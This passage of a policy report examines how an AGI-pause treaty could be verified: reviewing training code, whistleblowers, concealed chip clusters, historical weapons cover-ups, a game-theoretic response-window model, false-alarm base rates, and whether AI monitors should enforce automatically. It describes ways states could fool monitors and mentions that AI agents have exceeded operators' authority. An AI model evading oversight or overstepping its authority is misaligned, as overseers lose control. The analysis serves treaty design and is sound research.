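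Reviewing training code could catch a secret project at a later stage. Suppose a hidden team finds a better algorithm using a few undeclared chips. To get the full benefit, it would want a large cluster, and under a working treaty nearly all large clusters would be declared. An AI that checked the training code there against approved methods would flag the new algorithm. This could stop the researchers from using their discovery even if the monitor never caught them at work. Scher names no precedent for this check. It would miss a team with enough hidden chips to do the training too. The AI would also need a good record of what was known when the ban began, because companies keep many methods secret and it could mistake an old trade secret for a new discovery.

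Finally, an AI could scan scientific papers, public code and patent applications, and list the ones that appear to contain restricted research. The International Atomic Energy Agency already analyzes scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Scanning would catch people who publish openly, perhaps because they reject the ban on principle, but a covert project would publish nothing. For declared organizations, Scher also suggests that the authority review research plans before work starts and results before publication. Automated review could be much faster than review by the ethics boards that approve medical studies. But nobody can reliably predict where a line of research will lead, and computer scientists often share unfinished code in public, so a later review would come too late to keep it from spreading.

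### What still needs people

These systems would have nothing to read from a secret project. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding one, and neither needs new technology. Since 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers over \$2 billion. The MIRI draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that kept people from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. People inside a secret project might also report it because they were afraid of what they were building, a motive few employees of a dishonest bank would have. However, a government might see cash rewards as paying its citizens to betray it.

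The next step would be to interview researchers. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to question staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, though an official in the room could also frighten the researcher into staying silent. Lie detectors would add little for now, since scientists have not established that they work as a screening tool. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows inspections of any site at short notice, but no member has ever asked for one.

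Resident auditors would work inside declared organizations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, who walk around, read the daily logs and talk to staff. An auditor at an AI company might notice that a team had stopped discussing its work at lunch, which no code review would pick up. A government could still move its best researchers somewhere the auditors don't know about. Scher and colleagues therefore propose tracking where former frontier researchers work, and an AI could do much of that by comparing employment records with publications and travel. The AI could help interviewers decide whom to see first, but the evidence would still have to come from someone who knew about the hidden work.

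### When AI systems do the research

This monitoring becomes harder once AI systems do the research themselves. Whistleblowing and interviews only work if enough people know about a project. An AI system doesn't defect to another country, and its owner can copy it without hiring anyone.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic said that no measured part of the work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, six times the estimated technical staff of all the leading AI companies, although an agent is not equivalent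 to a researcher. These are the company's own numbers. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to rate work AI produced carries risks.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later carried out an outside check. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR's researchers had access to unpublished information from August 12 to October 29 and estimated that Anthropic was advancing about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. They attributed, with much uncertainty, around 80% of the speedup to AI use in research, and found that staff still used the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence from the public report, so readers must rely on METR's judgment more than usual.

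According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. An authority would need better information. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that could provide it, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff. If that share rose sharply, the authority could expect fewer people to witness the research.

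Automating research would make some monitoring easier. Much of an AI agent's work is text and code, so on a declared chip the monitor could read the research as it happened, which it can't do with a person's thoughts. Scher adds that close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people. Monitoring by AI may soon be the only practical way to check declared companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and outside auditors are unlikely to read faster than its own engineers.

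A secret project today needs both experts and compute, but Scher points out that with sufficiently capable AI models it would need only compute. The experiments and the AI models doing the research could all run on undeclared chips in one hidden data center, which he considers the hardest challenge for verification. He would try to keep capable models from being built or from spreading, for instance by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data. Such limits come too late for models that already exist, and he doubts that company security could stop a well-resourced state from stealing them.

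The MIRI draft concentrates on stopping new training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running. If METR's estimate is roughly right, that view no longer holds, and a treaty signed now would have to control the use of existing models from its first day.

A limit of sixteen undeclared H100 chips would not stop someone from setting a stolen AI model to work on new algorithms. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold a one-terabyte model, though they would limit how many agents could run at once. The person would not have to hire anyone, and owning the chips would be legal. From outside, the only sign would be an electricity load about equal to that of sixteen homes.

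## How a determined state could hide a project, and how long it would need

A government that wanted to build AGI in secret would have far more ways to hide it than one person with sixteen chips. It could classify its electricity records, close its airspace to foreign drones and threaten officials who might talk. Satellites can find most sites with 10,000 H100s or more, but only if the owner makes no effort to hide them.

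Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can confidently rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner tries to conceal them. They add that a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal, and Scher and colleagues also consider sites above 100,000 hard to hide. A site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP within 28 hours. It would need 117 days at the upper end of that range, and more than three years at the lower end, to exceed the $10^{27}$ FLOP limit that Aguirre and Miotti propose.

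Koopmanschap and Barten use the million or so chips whose owners they expect to remain untraced as a rough upper bound on the number a state could hide. A million H100s in one place could perform $10^{27}$ FLOP in 12 days. This bound may be too high, because the untraced chips are probably spread over many countries and no single government could gather them all. It may also be too low, because a government could hide chips whose owner everyone knows. Koopmanschap and Barten call active concealment "under-investigated" and consider the range of what is possible very uncertain.

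The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, describes a Plan A in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and later pause AI development for five years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group expects that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips, and probably many more by 2029 as the world's total grows.

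### What cheating costs and what it leaves behind

The easiest time to hide chips is before an agreement exists, when buying them is legal and nobody is counting. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes a precedent in which Huawei stockpiled chip components, including high-bandwidth memory, before US export controls on them took effect. A state that hoarded 100,000 H100s would spend about \$3 billion and get no benefit until it used them. If the authority tracked new production, the state also couldn't replace chips that broke. The main evidence against it would be the difference between what manufacturers sold and what owners declared. Foreign sellers keep many of the sales records, so the state couldn't destroy them all.

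Trade records can prove that somebody is diverting chips long before they show how many. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about 3% of the world's stock, roughly as much as the American company xAI had at the time. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips worth \$13.4 million in total, enough to buy around 430 H100s. It counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents, and believes the true volume is almost certainly higher.

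A state could also put its chips inside a site that already has a reason to use a lot of electricity, such as a steel mill or an ordinary data center. Scher and Thiergart note that AI chips don't look very distinctive, and that many existing data centers already have enough power for a modest hidden cluster. But hiding a cluster makes it harder to build and repair. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser examined an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed, in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). They found that existing types of cable could deliver the 150 to 200 MW the cluster would need, and that seawater would cool it easily.

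The main obstacle to hiding a training cluster in sealed capsules on the seabed is repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many faults need a person to unplug a connector or clean a cable, which nobody could do inside a sealed capsule, so the owner would have to install plenty of spare connections and chips in advance.

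Teague and colleagues think a hider would be more likely to choose an underground site or a disguised industrial one than an underwater one. They expect that a working underwater cluster would be hard to detect by its heat, except in shallow, calm water, but that its construction would be conspicuous, partly because only 20 to 30 ships in the world may be able to lay the power cable. Construction on land attracts much less attention, but the builder still needs suppliers for cooling equipment and other specialized parts. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' records to find hidden sites, and checking that declared data centers contain no hidden rooms.

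Spreading the work over many small sites avoids the need for one conspicuous building. The MIRI draft forbids this too, but an owner caught with one small site could deny any link to the others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports a simulation of such networks, which led MIRI to add the memory limit on undeclared clusters. The limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. Such a network would have tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one to set it up and maintain it. MIRI argues that the owner could never be sure all of them would keep quiet. Inspectors who found one site might also be able to trace its connections to the rest.

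This argument is much weaker for smaller runs. A hundred sites with sixteen H100s each could pass the draft's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about a week at full efficiency, or in ten weeks if slow connections cut efficiency to a tenth. A few technicians could look after all the sites.

A state that misreports the work at a declared site doesn't need to build a secret one. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the owner might hide a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP among thousands of legal jobs. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would occupy the whole site for almost four months, and the owner would need a false explanation for all of that compute. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have used \$1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Inspectors would be suspicious before re-running any calculations. The false declarations would also stay on file, so inspectors could test them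 later.

If inspectors ask to visit, the state can refuse or stall. Scher points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline might give a state enough time to empty a room with a hundred chips, but probably not a hall with 10,000 chips in about 1,250 servers. A refusal would raise suspicion but prove nothing, since governments also keep foreigners away from sites that hold unrelated military secrets.

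### Secret weapons programs

Scher expects that a search for hidden AI projects might use the methods intelligence agencies have used against secret weapons programs. Those methods have a mixed record.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its germ weapons program, partly behind a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The program employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Western officials who suspected a leak couldn't prove it. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the program from the inside. As president of Russia, Boris Yeltsin later admitted the violation, which Finke cites as an example of a party confessing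 that it broke a treaty.

Iran built a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz without telling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An exiled opposition group revealed it in August 2002, about two years after construction began. The next year the IAEA asked to take samples at a workshop in Tehran. Iran delayed the sampling for months while it refurbished the building, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran had a second plant, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran had reported it to the IAEA only a few days earlier, but the three countries' intelligence agencies had been watching it for some time.

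Syria built a reactor in the desert near the Euphrates, inside a plain building that concealed its shape. Satellites had photographed the building for years, but the strongest evidence was a set of photographs from inside it. Israel bombed the building in September 2007. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building before inspectors arrived the following June, but they still found traces of uranium in soil samples.

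Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a large secret enrichment program. In 2002 the American and British governments made the opposite mistake, claiming that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and working on a nuclear bomb. United Nations inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections over the next few months without finding any such programs, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. An American-led survey group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Part of the case for war came from an Iraqi informant who had invented a story about mobile germ laboratories.

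Where the suspicion was right, much of the proof came from people with inside knowledge, and it came slowly. Pasechnik defected seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the convention, and Syria had been building its reactor for about six years when Israel bombed it.

### What is different about AI

An AI project would leave fewer physical traces than any of these programs. A data center can't leak anthrax, and chips leave no residue that inspectors could find with a swab once the chips are gone. A state could also truck a small cluster to another site, which it couldn't do with a reactor. Scher considers AI research harder to detect than past weapons programs because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical presence, and research needs relatively few of them.

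If the compute limit is high, a project that exceeds it must be large, which makes it harder to hide. To perform $10^{27}$ FLOP within a year, a state would need about 32,000 H100s running continuously. It would also need builders, suppliers and a permanent repair staff, any of whom might talk. However, the Soviet program had tens of thousands of employees and kept its secret for well over a decade, so a large staff doesn't guarantee an early leak in a country where people fear the government.

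Better algorithms would gradually reduce this disadvantage. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, after three years 10,000 hidden H100s could do in about six weeks what would take them more than three years today. A research ban would slow this progress, and some of the chips would have failed by then.

Automated researchers would also help a state hide a project, but they would run on the same hidden chips as the experiments and training, so a project with only a few thousand chips would have to choose among them. The authority would therefore have its best chance of finding a secret project in the first year or two of an agreement, when the state would still need a large site and many people.

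### The response window

The response window is the time a country has to act before a rival's secret advance succeeds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this window for a pause between two rival countries. In this model, the window starts on the day the cheating starts, so the longer a violation goes unnoticed, the less time is left to respond.

In the main example, the leader has paused at the point where AI can automate the work of machine-learning engineers, and the follower has paused six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes, it progresses partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader already knows. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. The follower covers the last stretch mostly through its own research and takes 12 months to close the six-month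 gap.

The follower could then overtake a leader that was still waiting. Gan assigns a value to each outcome:

- $C = 2.5$ for each country if both keep to the pause
- $R = 1.0$ for each country if both race
- $T = 3.2$ for a cheater that nobody answers
- $S = 0.6$ for the country that keeps waiting while its rival cheats

If the waiting country finds out in time, it restarts its own program, and both countries get the racing value of 1.0. Cheating therefore yields 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it is caught in time, while honesty yields a certain 2.5. A 32% chance of being caught in time makes the two equally attractive. At that level of monitoring, 68% of attempts to cheat would still succeed, so the agreement depends on the odds deterring governments from trying.

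Monitoring uncovers a violation at a random moment, at an average rate of $m$ findings per month. The chance of a finding within a window of $w$ months is $1-e^{-mw}$, so a shorter window requires more monitoring to reach 32%. Monitoring costs each country $\eta m$, where $\eta$ is 27 in the example, and neither country will pay more than it gains from cooperating instead of racing. When both countries have the same values and costs, cooperation can hold only if

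$$\frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{T-R}{C-R}\;\le\;\frac{C-R}{\eta}.$$

The left side is the monitoring needed to deter cheating, and the right side is the most monitoring that either country will pay for. With Gan's numbers, the window must be at least 6.89 months.

The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating later has the same distance to cover but more chips.

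| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Months needed to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9, and after that the benefits of cooperation no longer justify the monitoring it needs. A fixed detection standard could fail even sooner. If the follower began cheating in month 12 and the leader noticed ten months later, the leader would have met a one-year standard but would already have been overtaken.

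The date when cooperation would end depends heavily on the assumptions. If both countries also did the same safety research and could verify it, cooperation would hold until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. If the leader needed two months to restart, cooperation would end at month 10.9. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would hold at the original monitoring cost. This last case matters for the United States and China because an agreement between near equals would need much better monitoring.

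Gan says that the values and costs are illustrative, so the conclusion that the window shrinks is better supported than any particular month the model gives. The model also assumes that every finding is true and that a temporary lead is worth having. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the leader, but if the leader waited the full 36 months and then restarted, it would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A government that cared only about getting there first would have little reason to cheat.

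In Gan's model, the follower also cheats with its whole national program, which keeps gaining chips. If the authority controlled all new production, a project confined to chips that a state hid before the agreement would gain no more. With no growth in compute, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about 15 months no matter when the cheating starts, more than twice the required minimum. This is a strong argument for tracking new chips even if old ones stay hidden. The project could still speed up by finding better algorithms, and 15 months is much less time than it took to expose the Soviet or Syrian programs.

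### Leaving openly

A state could also leave the agreement openly. Finke recommends letting members withdraw after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months. He wants members to be able to stay ahead if a country that is far behind and outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data center. If no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would leave the withdrawal clause out. The MIRI draft is stricter, with 12 months' notice and the loss of large chip clusters.

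Withdrawal clauses have caused disputes before. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but changed its mind before the notice ran out. It left in 2003, though many members don't recognize its departure. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it needed defenses against terrorists and rogue states. Finke thinks the Washington Naval Treaty worked relatively well. It bound its members for about 14 years, until the end of 1936, because Japan had given the required two years' notice in December 1934.

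A determined state might be able to leave a treaty even if the treaty has no withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes lets a state withdraw after an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks that sudden progress by a country outside the treaty might qualify.

Four months is also about how long 100,000 H100s would need to perform $10^{27}$ FLOP. A state that started such a run on the day it gave notice could finish it before it formally left. The other members would know about the run only if the state let their inspectors stay until the end.

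## False alarms, and whether humans or the AI should decide to act

Most of the buildings that a monitor flags as possible secret AI projects will be innocent, even if its tests are good. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings with enough power and cooling for an illegal cluster, and 3 of them contain one. If a test flags 90% of the real sites and 1% of the innocent buildings, it will raise about 103 alarms on average, and fewer than 3 of them will be real.

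If a share $p$ of the buildings hide a cluster, and the test flags a share $d$ of the real sites and a share $f$ of the innocent buildings, the chance that a flagged building is a real site is

$$P=\frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)}.$$

Here $P$ is 2.6%. Many people would guess closer to 90% because they overlook how rare the real sites are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that even extremely accurate mass surveillance will flag many innocent people because real targets are so rare, and that European courts and lawmakers struggle to allow for this.

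More tests help a great deal if their errors are independent. The table assumes that every test has the same error rates and that the monitor raises an alarm only when all of them flag a building.

| Tests that must agree | Real sites flagged | Innocent buildings flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Same share among a million buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 100 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
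| 2 | 2.4 | 1 | 71% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 99.5% | 69% |

The last column is closer to the problem of finding small clusters, since millions of businesses use about as much electricity as 100 H100s.

Requiring the tests to agree also means missing more real sites. Three tests would all flag a given real site only 73% of the time, so there is a 61% chance of missing at least one of the three real sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection, but that holds only if an alarm from any one method counts. With two tests, that rule would find 99% of the real sites and flag about 200 innocent buildings.

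The figure of 3 hidden sites is a guess, and nobody has a good way to get a better estimate. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project's team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain. If a country had no hidden sites, a single test would still raise 100 false alarms.

### Tests that fail together

Real tests are often wrong about the same buildings. A cold-storage warehouse uses power all night and gives off heat, so it could look suspicious in both electricity records and infrared images. If the second test flagged half of the innocent buildings that the first one flagged, only 4.6% of the remaining alarms would be real, instead of 71%. Scher and Thiergart note that some ways of detecting underground sites may not distinguish a data center from other construction, so a new subway tunnel might set off several sensors.

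A government hiding a project can also create shared errors on purpose. It may control the utility records, building permits and customs data, and could falsify all three to describe a smelter. Or it could fill 100 empty warehouses with electric heaters and industrial chillers. At one megawatt each and ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about \$88 million a year, and even an alarm that passed three tests would then have only a 2% chance of being real. Inspectors who looked inside would find the heaters suspicious, but they would have to visit many warehouses to find the three that held real projects.

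*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will flood us with disinformation and noise, and concludes that human sources will become more important. An informant can lie, but decoy heaters in a warehouse won't fool someone who works at the real site. They wouldn't fool inspectors who visit the warehouse either, and Baker and colleagues think satellite images would be especially useful when inspectors can visit the suspect sites.

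### How much certainty is enough

Let $B$ be the harm from missing a real project, $C$ the harm from acting against an innocent site, and $p$ now the chance that a particular site is real. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $pB$, while acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. Acting is therefore better on average when

$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If missing a project and raiding an innocent site were equally bad, the monitor should act when the probability of a hidden project is above 50%. If missing a project were 1,000 times worse, it should act above 0.1%. All 103 alarms from a single test pass that threshold, so the monitor would raid all 103 sites, including the 100 innocent ones. At a ratio of 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%, which is below the 0.03% of buildings that contain a hidden cluster, so the monitor should raid all 10,000 buildings without testing any.

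Bostrom describes a similar policy, without endorsing it, for a world where individuals can destroy cities. Governments might jail anyone who, according to some unreliable indicators, had more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy one. That threshold implies that missing an attacker is about 99 times as bad as jailing an innocent person. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public might well accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

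For AGI, the ratio depends on assumptions that nobody can check. If a missed project has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people and a mistaken raid kills 100, the threshold is about one in eight million. If the building belongs to a nuclear power and a mistaken strike has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills a billion people, the threshold rises to 1.2%. These numbers are invented, but a programmer would have to put similar ones into an automatic enforcer, because there are no past cases it could learn them from.

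The rule also assumes that the total harm from errors is the sum of the harm from each one. But a hundred mistaken strikes in a week would probably end the agreement, and the monitor would lose its access to records and sites everywhere.

A larger flaw is that the rule allows only two choices. Take the cost of a mistaken strike as 1, of a missed project as 1,000, and of an inspection as 0.01. Inspecting all 103 sites costs about 1 in total, while striking them costs 100. Inspection does give a real project some extra time. If there is a chance $\delta$ that the project succeeds or disappears in the meantime, inspection still beats striking as long as

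$$0.01+1000\,p\,\delta<1-p.$$

If an alarm has a $p$ of 2.6%, $\delta$ must stay below about 3.7%. A training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP on 100,000 H100s takes 117 days, so the chance that it finishes on any given day is under 1%. Inspectors who arrive within a day would usually be quick enough, unless the owner could empty the building first.

An organization can adopt a rule that favors false alarms over misses without writing down any numbers. In 1981, the KGB's "main objective" became not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov (National Security Archive, 2018). By 1983, some Soviet leaders feared that the West would attack under cover of a NATO exercise. An American review later concluded that the United States may have placed relations on a "hair trigger" that year, as The World's *Declassified document casts a new light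 on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports. The coming deployment of new American missiles in Europe also contributed to the scare, but officers ordered not to miss an attack have little reason to report that they found nothing.

### From reporting to acting

A time-limited veto falls between a detection-only monitor and autonomous enforcement. The monitor announces what it intends to do and goes ahead unless officials object before a deadline. In practice, when officials are asleep, divided or afraid to decide, a detection-only monitor takes no enforcement action, while the other two designs go ahead.

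Arms control already has a time-limited veto. When a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requests a challenge inspection, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. There a government makes the accusation, but a treaty on AGI could let an AI make it.

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, where a human officer decides what to do, is close to the detection-only end. In a variant, the system would send an anonymous recording to 100 random citizens and pass it to the authorities if at least 10 found it suspicious. If each citizen wrongly found a recording suspicious 5% of the time, and their errors were independent, the vote would remove 97% of the false alarms. However, the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because all 100 would be watching the same misleading video.

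Goertzel's AI Nanny would itself decide when to act. It would be inhibited from actions that a strong majority would oppose, but people would have no veto, because the Nanny would predict how they felt and they might never learn of the plan. Agreements between states leave the decision with people. So does *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, which predicts that states will disable rivals' threatening AI projects before they can give anyone a decisive advantage.

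### The case for automatic action

An AI can act within seconds, but speed matters only if officials would use up much of the response window deciding. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, deterring a cheater requires a monitoring rate proportional to $1/(w-d)$, where $w$ is the window and $d$ is the time officials take to decide. If they take a month, the required rate rises by 9% when the window is 12 months and doubles when it is two months.

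The better argument for an automatic response is that it would make the threat of a response more credible. With Gan's numbers, a government will cheat unless it sees at least a 32% chance that its rival will catch it and respond in time. If the rival would respond to only half of the violations it found, it would have to find 64% of them. If it would respond to fewer than 32%, even perfect detection would not deter cheating. Governments would probably hesitate in some cases, because the accused state may be a trading partner or have nuclear weapons. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China each block an inspection of its own sites. If the response were automatic, a cheater could not hope that other governments would argue until it was too late.

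Attackers can also bribe or threaten officials. An AI has no money or family to target, but the people who maintain it do, and an attacker could feed it false data. Automation helps against corruption only if outsiders can check the software and the sensors.

A commitment also has to be public to deter anyone, so others can study it. If a state learned that the monitor automatically attacked any site that three tests flagged, it could try to make a rival's hospital trigger all three.

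### The case for human decision

People can use information that nobody thought to give the AI. They may know that a strange building is a secret military laboratory, or that the accusation came from a government with a grudge. They can also call the other side before acting. If an AI bombed a site in a nuclear-armed country, that country's leaders would have to decide quickly whether a rival had ordered the attack, and they might not believe a rival who truthfully said that nobody had.

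Someone should also be accountable for mistakes. If an autonomous system carried out a wrongful strike, its designers, its operators and the member governments could blame one another. Koopmanschap and Barten leave to later research what should trigger a response to a violation and how states would settle disputes over it. Both questions would need answers before anyone automated the response.

A monitor could undo or compensate for many of its mistakes, for example by unlocking a data center or paying for a day of lost work, but it couldn't undo deaths or a war. AI agents have also already exceeded the authority their operators gave them.

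### Whether people really check

Even if officials make the final decision, they may approve whatever the AI recommends, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, 59% of its users responded correctly, compared with 97% of those without it. When it recommended a wrong action, its users followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. In a related simulator study of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut down the engine.

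A real weapon system produced a similar error in March 2003, during the Iraq War, when an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on the plane.

Not every experiment finds this effect. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, because people can also defer too much to experts.

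None of these experiments resembles a council with a week to study satellite photographs, so their results apply best to a veto with a short deadline. If a monitor gave one panel 24 hours to review 103 alarms, the panel would have about 14 minutes for each if it never slept. It would probably approve nearly everything or, after the first fifty false alarms, reject nearly everything. A state with something to hide could try to cause either result by deliberately setting off alarms.

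The review would be more meaningful if a second group judged the evidence before learning what the AI recommended. Managers could also mix in cases they knew to be false, as airport security managers do with images of weapons, and count how many the officials approved. A panel that approved most of the planted cases would delay action while doing little to prevent false alarms.

### False nuclear alarms

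On November 9, 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. Missile launch crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Six minutes later, satellites had not confirmed an attack, and leaders decided against retaliation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that radar stations saw no missiles either, and that low tension with the Soviet Union made staff skeptical from the start. A technician had loaded a training tape by mistake, though the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives a different apparent cause, the routine testing of an overworked computer.

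The following June, screens showed 2 missiles, then none, then 200, according to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning June 3 1980*. A faulty computer chip caused the error. Three days later the computers produced almost the same information, and some bomber crews started their engines again, according to the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that he considered the situation very serious.

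On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing. He reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

These incidents support the case for independent tests. Separate sensors exposed the error in 1979, and Petrov also had a reason for doubt that didn't come from the satellites. But engineers could have programmed a machine to wait for radar confirmation, so the incidents don't prove that an automatic system would have launched. Petrov had no authority to launch, and his superiors might have rejected a false report. Nobody was trying to deceive the sensors, as the owner of a hidden data center would. Four correct decisions are also weak evidence of human reliability,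 because officials who got one alarm in five wrong would still have a 41% chance of handling four in a row correctly.

The Soviet government feared having too little time to act in a nuclear war, so it automated part of the launch process with a system called Perimeter, in service from 1985. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, it would pass authority to launch to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could send up rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers, but by most accounts they didn't build it.

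Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less tempting, since leaders could wait for proof of an attack and still expect retaliation if they died. But it is a weak precedent for an AI monitor, because nuclear explosions are much easier to recognize than a secret training run, and the system never had to make a real decision. The Soviet government also kept it secret, so it could hardly deter anyone.

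### Automating the steps that people can undo

During the American false alarms, crews prepared their missiles and bombers within minutes and returned to normal when the warnings proved false, while the decision to launch stayed with the president. As a similar compromise, an AI monitor could prepare a response and leave humans to decide whether to carry it out.

| Step | Who decides | Damage from a mistake |
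|---|---|---|
| Request records, take new images | AI | Little |
| Inspect the site | AI, unless a large majority of officials object within 12 hours | Possible leak of secrets |
| Freeze chips that need regular licenses | AI, but the freeze ends after a week unless officials extend it | Lost work, interrupted services |
| Sabotage, seizure of chips or military attack | Governments | Possibly deaths or war |

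A temporary freeze on a single site would follow the same idea as the thirty-day emergency limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues. It would remove much of the benefit of stalling without letting the AI make a permanent decision.

A freeze can be lifted, but some of the harm it does may be permanent. It might interrupt a hospital's software, and someone could ruin a competitor by faking signs of a violation to trigger repeated freezes. The treaty would need to limit the number of freezes and compensate owners for mistaken ones. Even a harmless step can provoke another country, as scrambling bombers might have done if tensions had been higher.

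For a large run at a declared site, the compromise works well. Suppose an owner starts an illegal run of $10^{27}$ FLOP on 100,000 licensed H100s. Offline licensing would let the monitor withhold the next license. If licenses last a week, the run would stop with more than 90% of the work unfinished. Officials would then have a week to examine the evidence and could extend the freeze if they needed longer.

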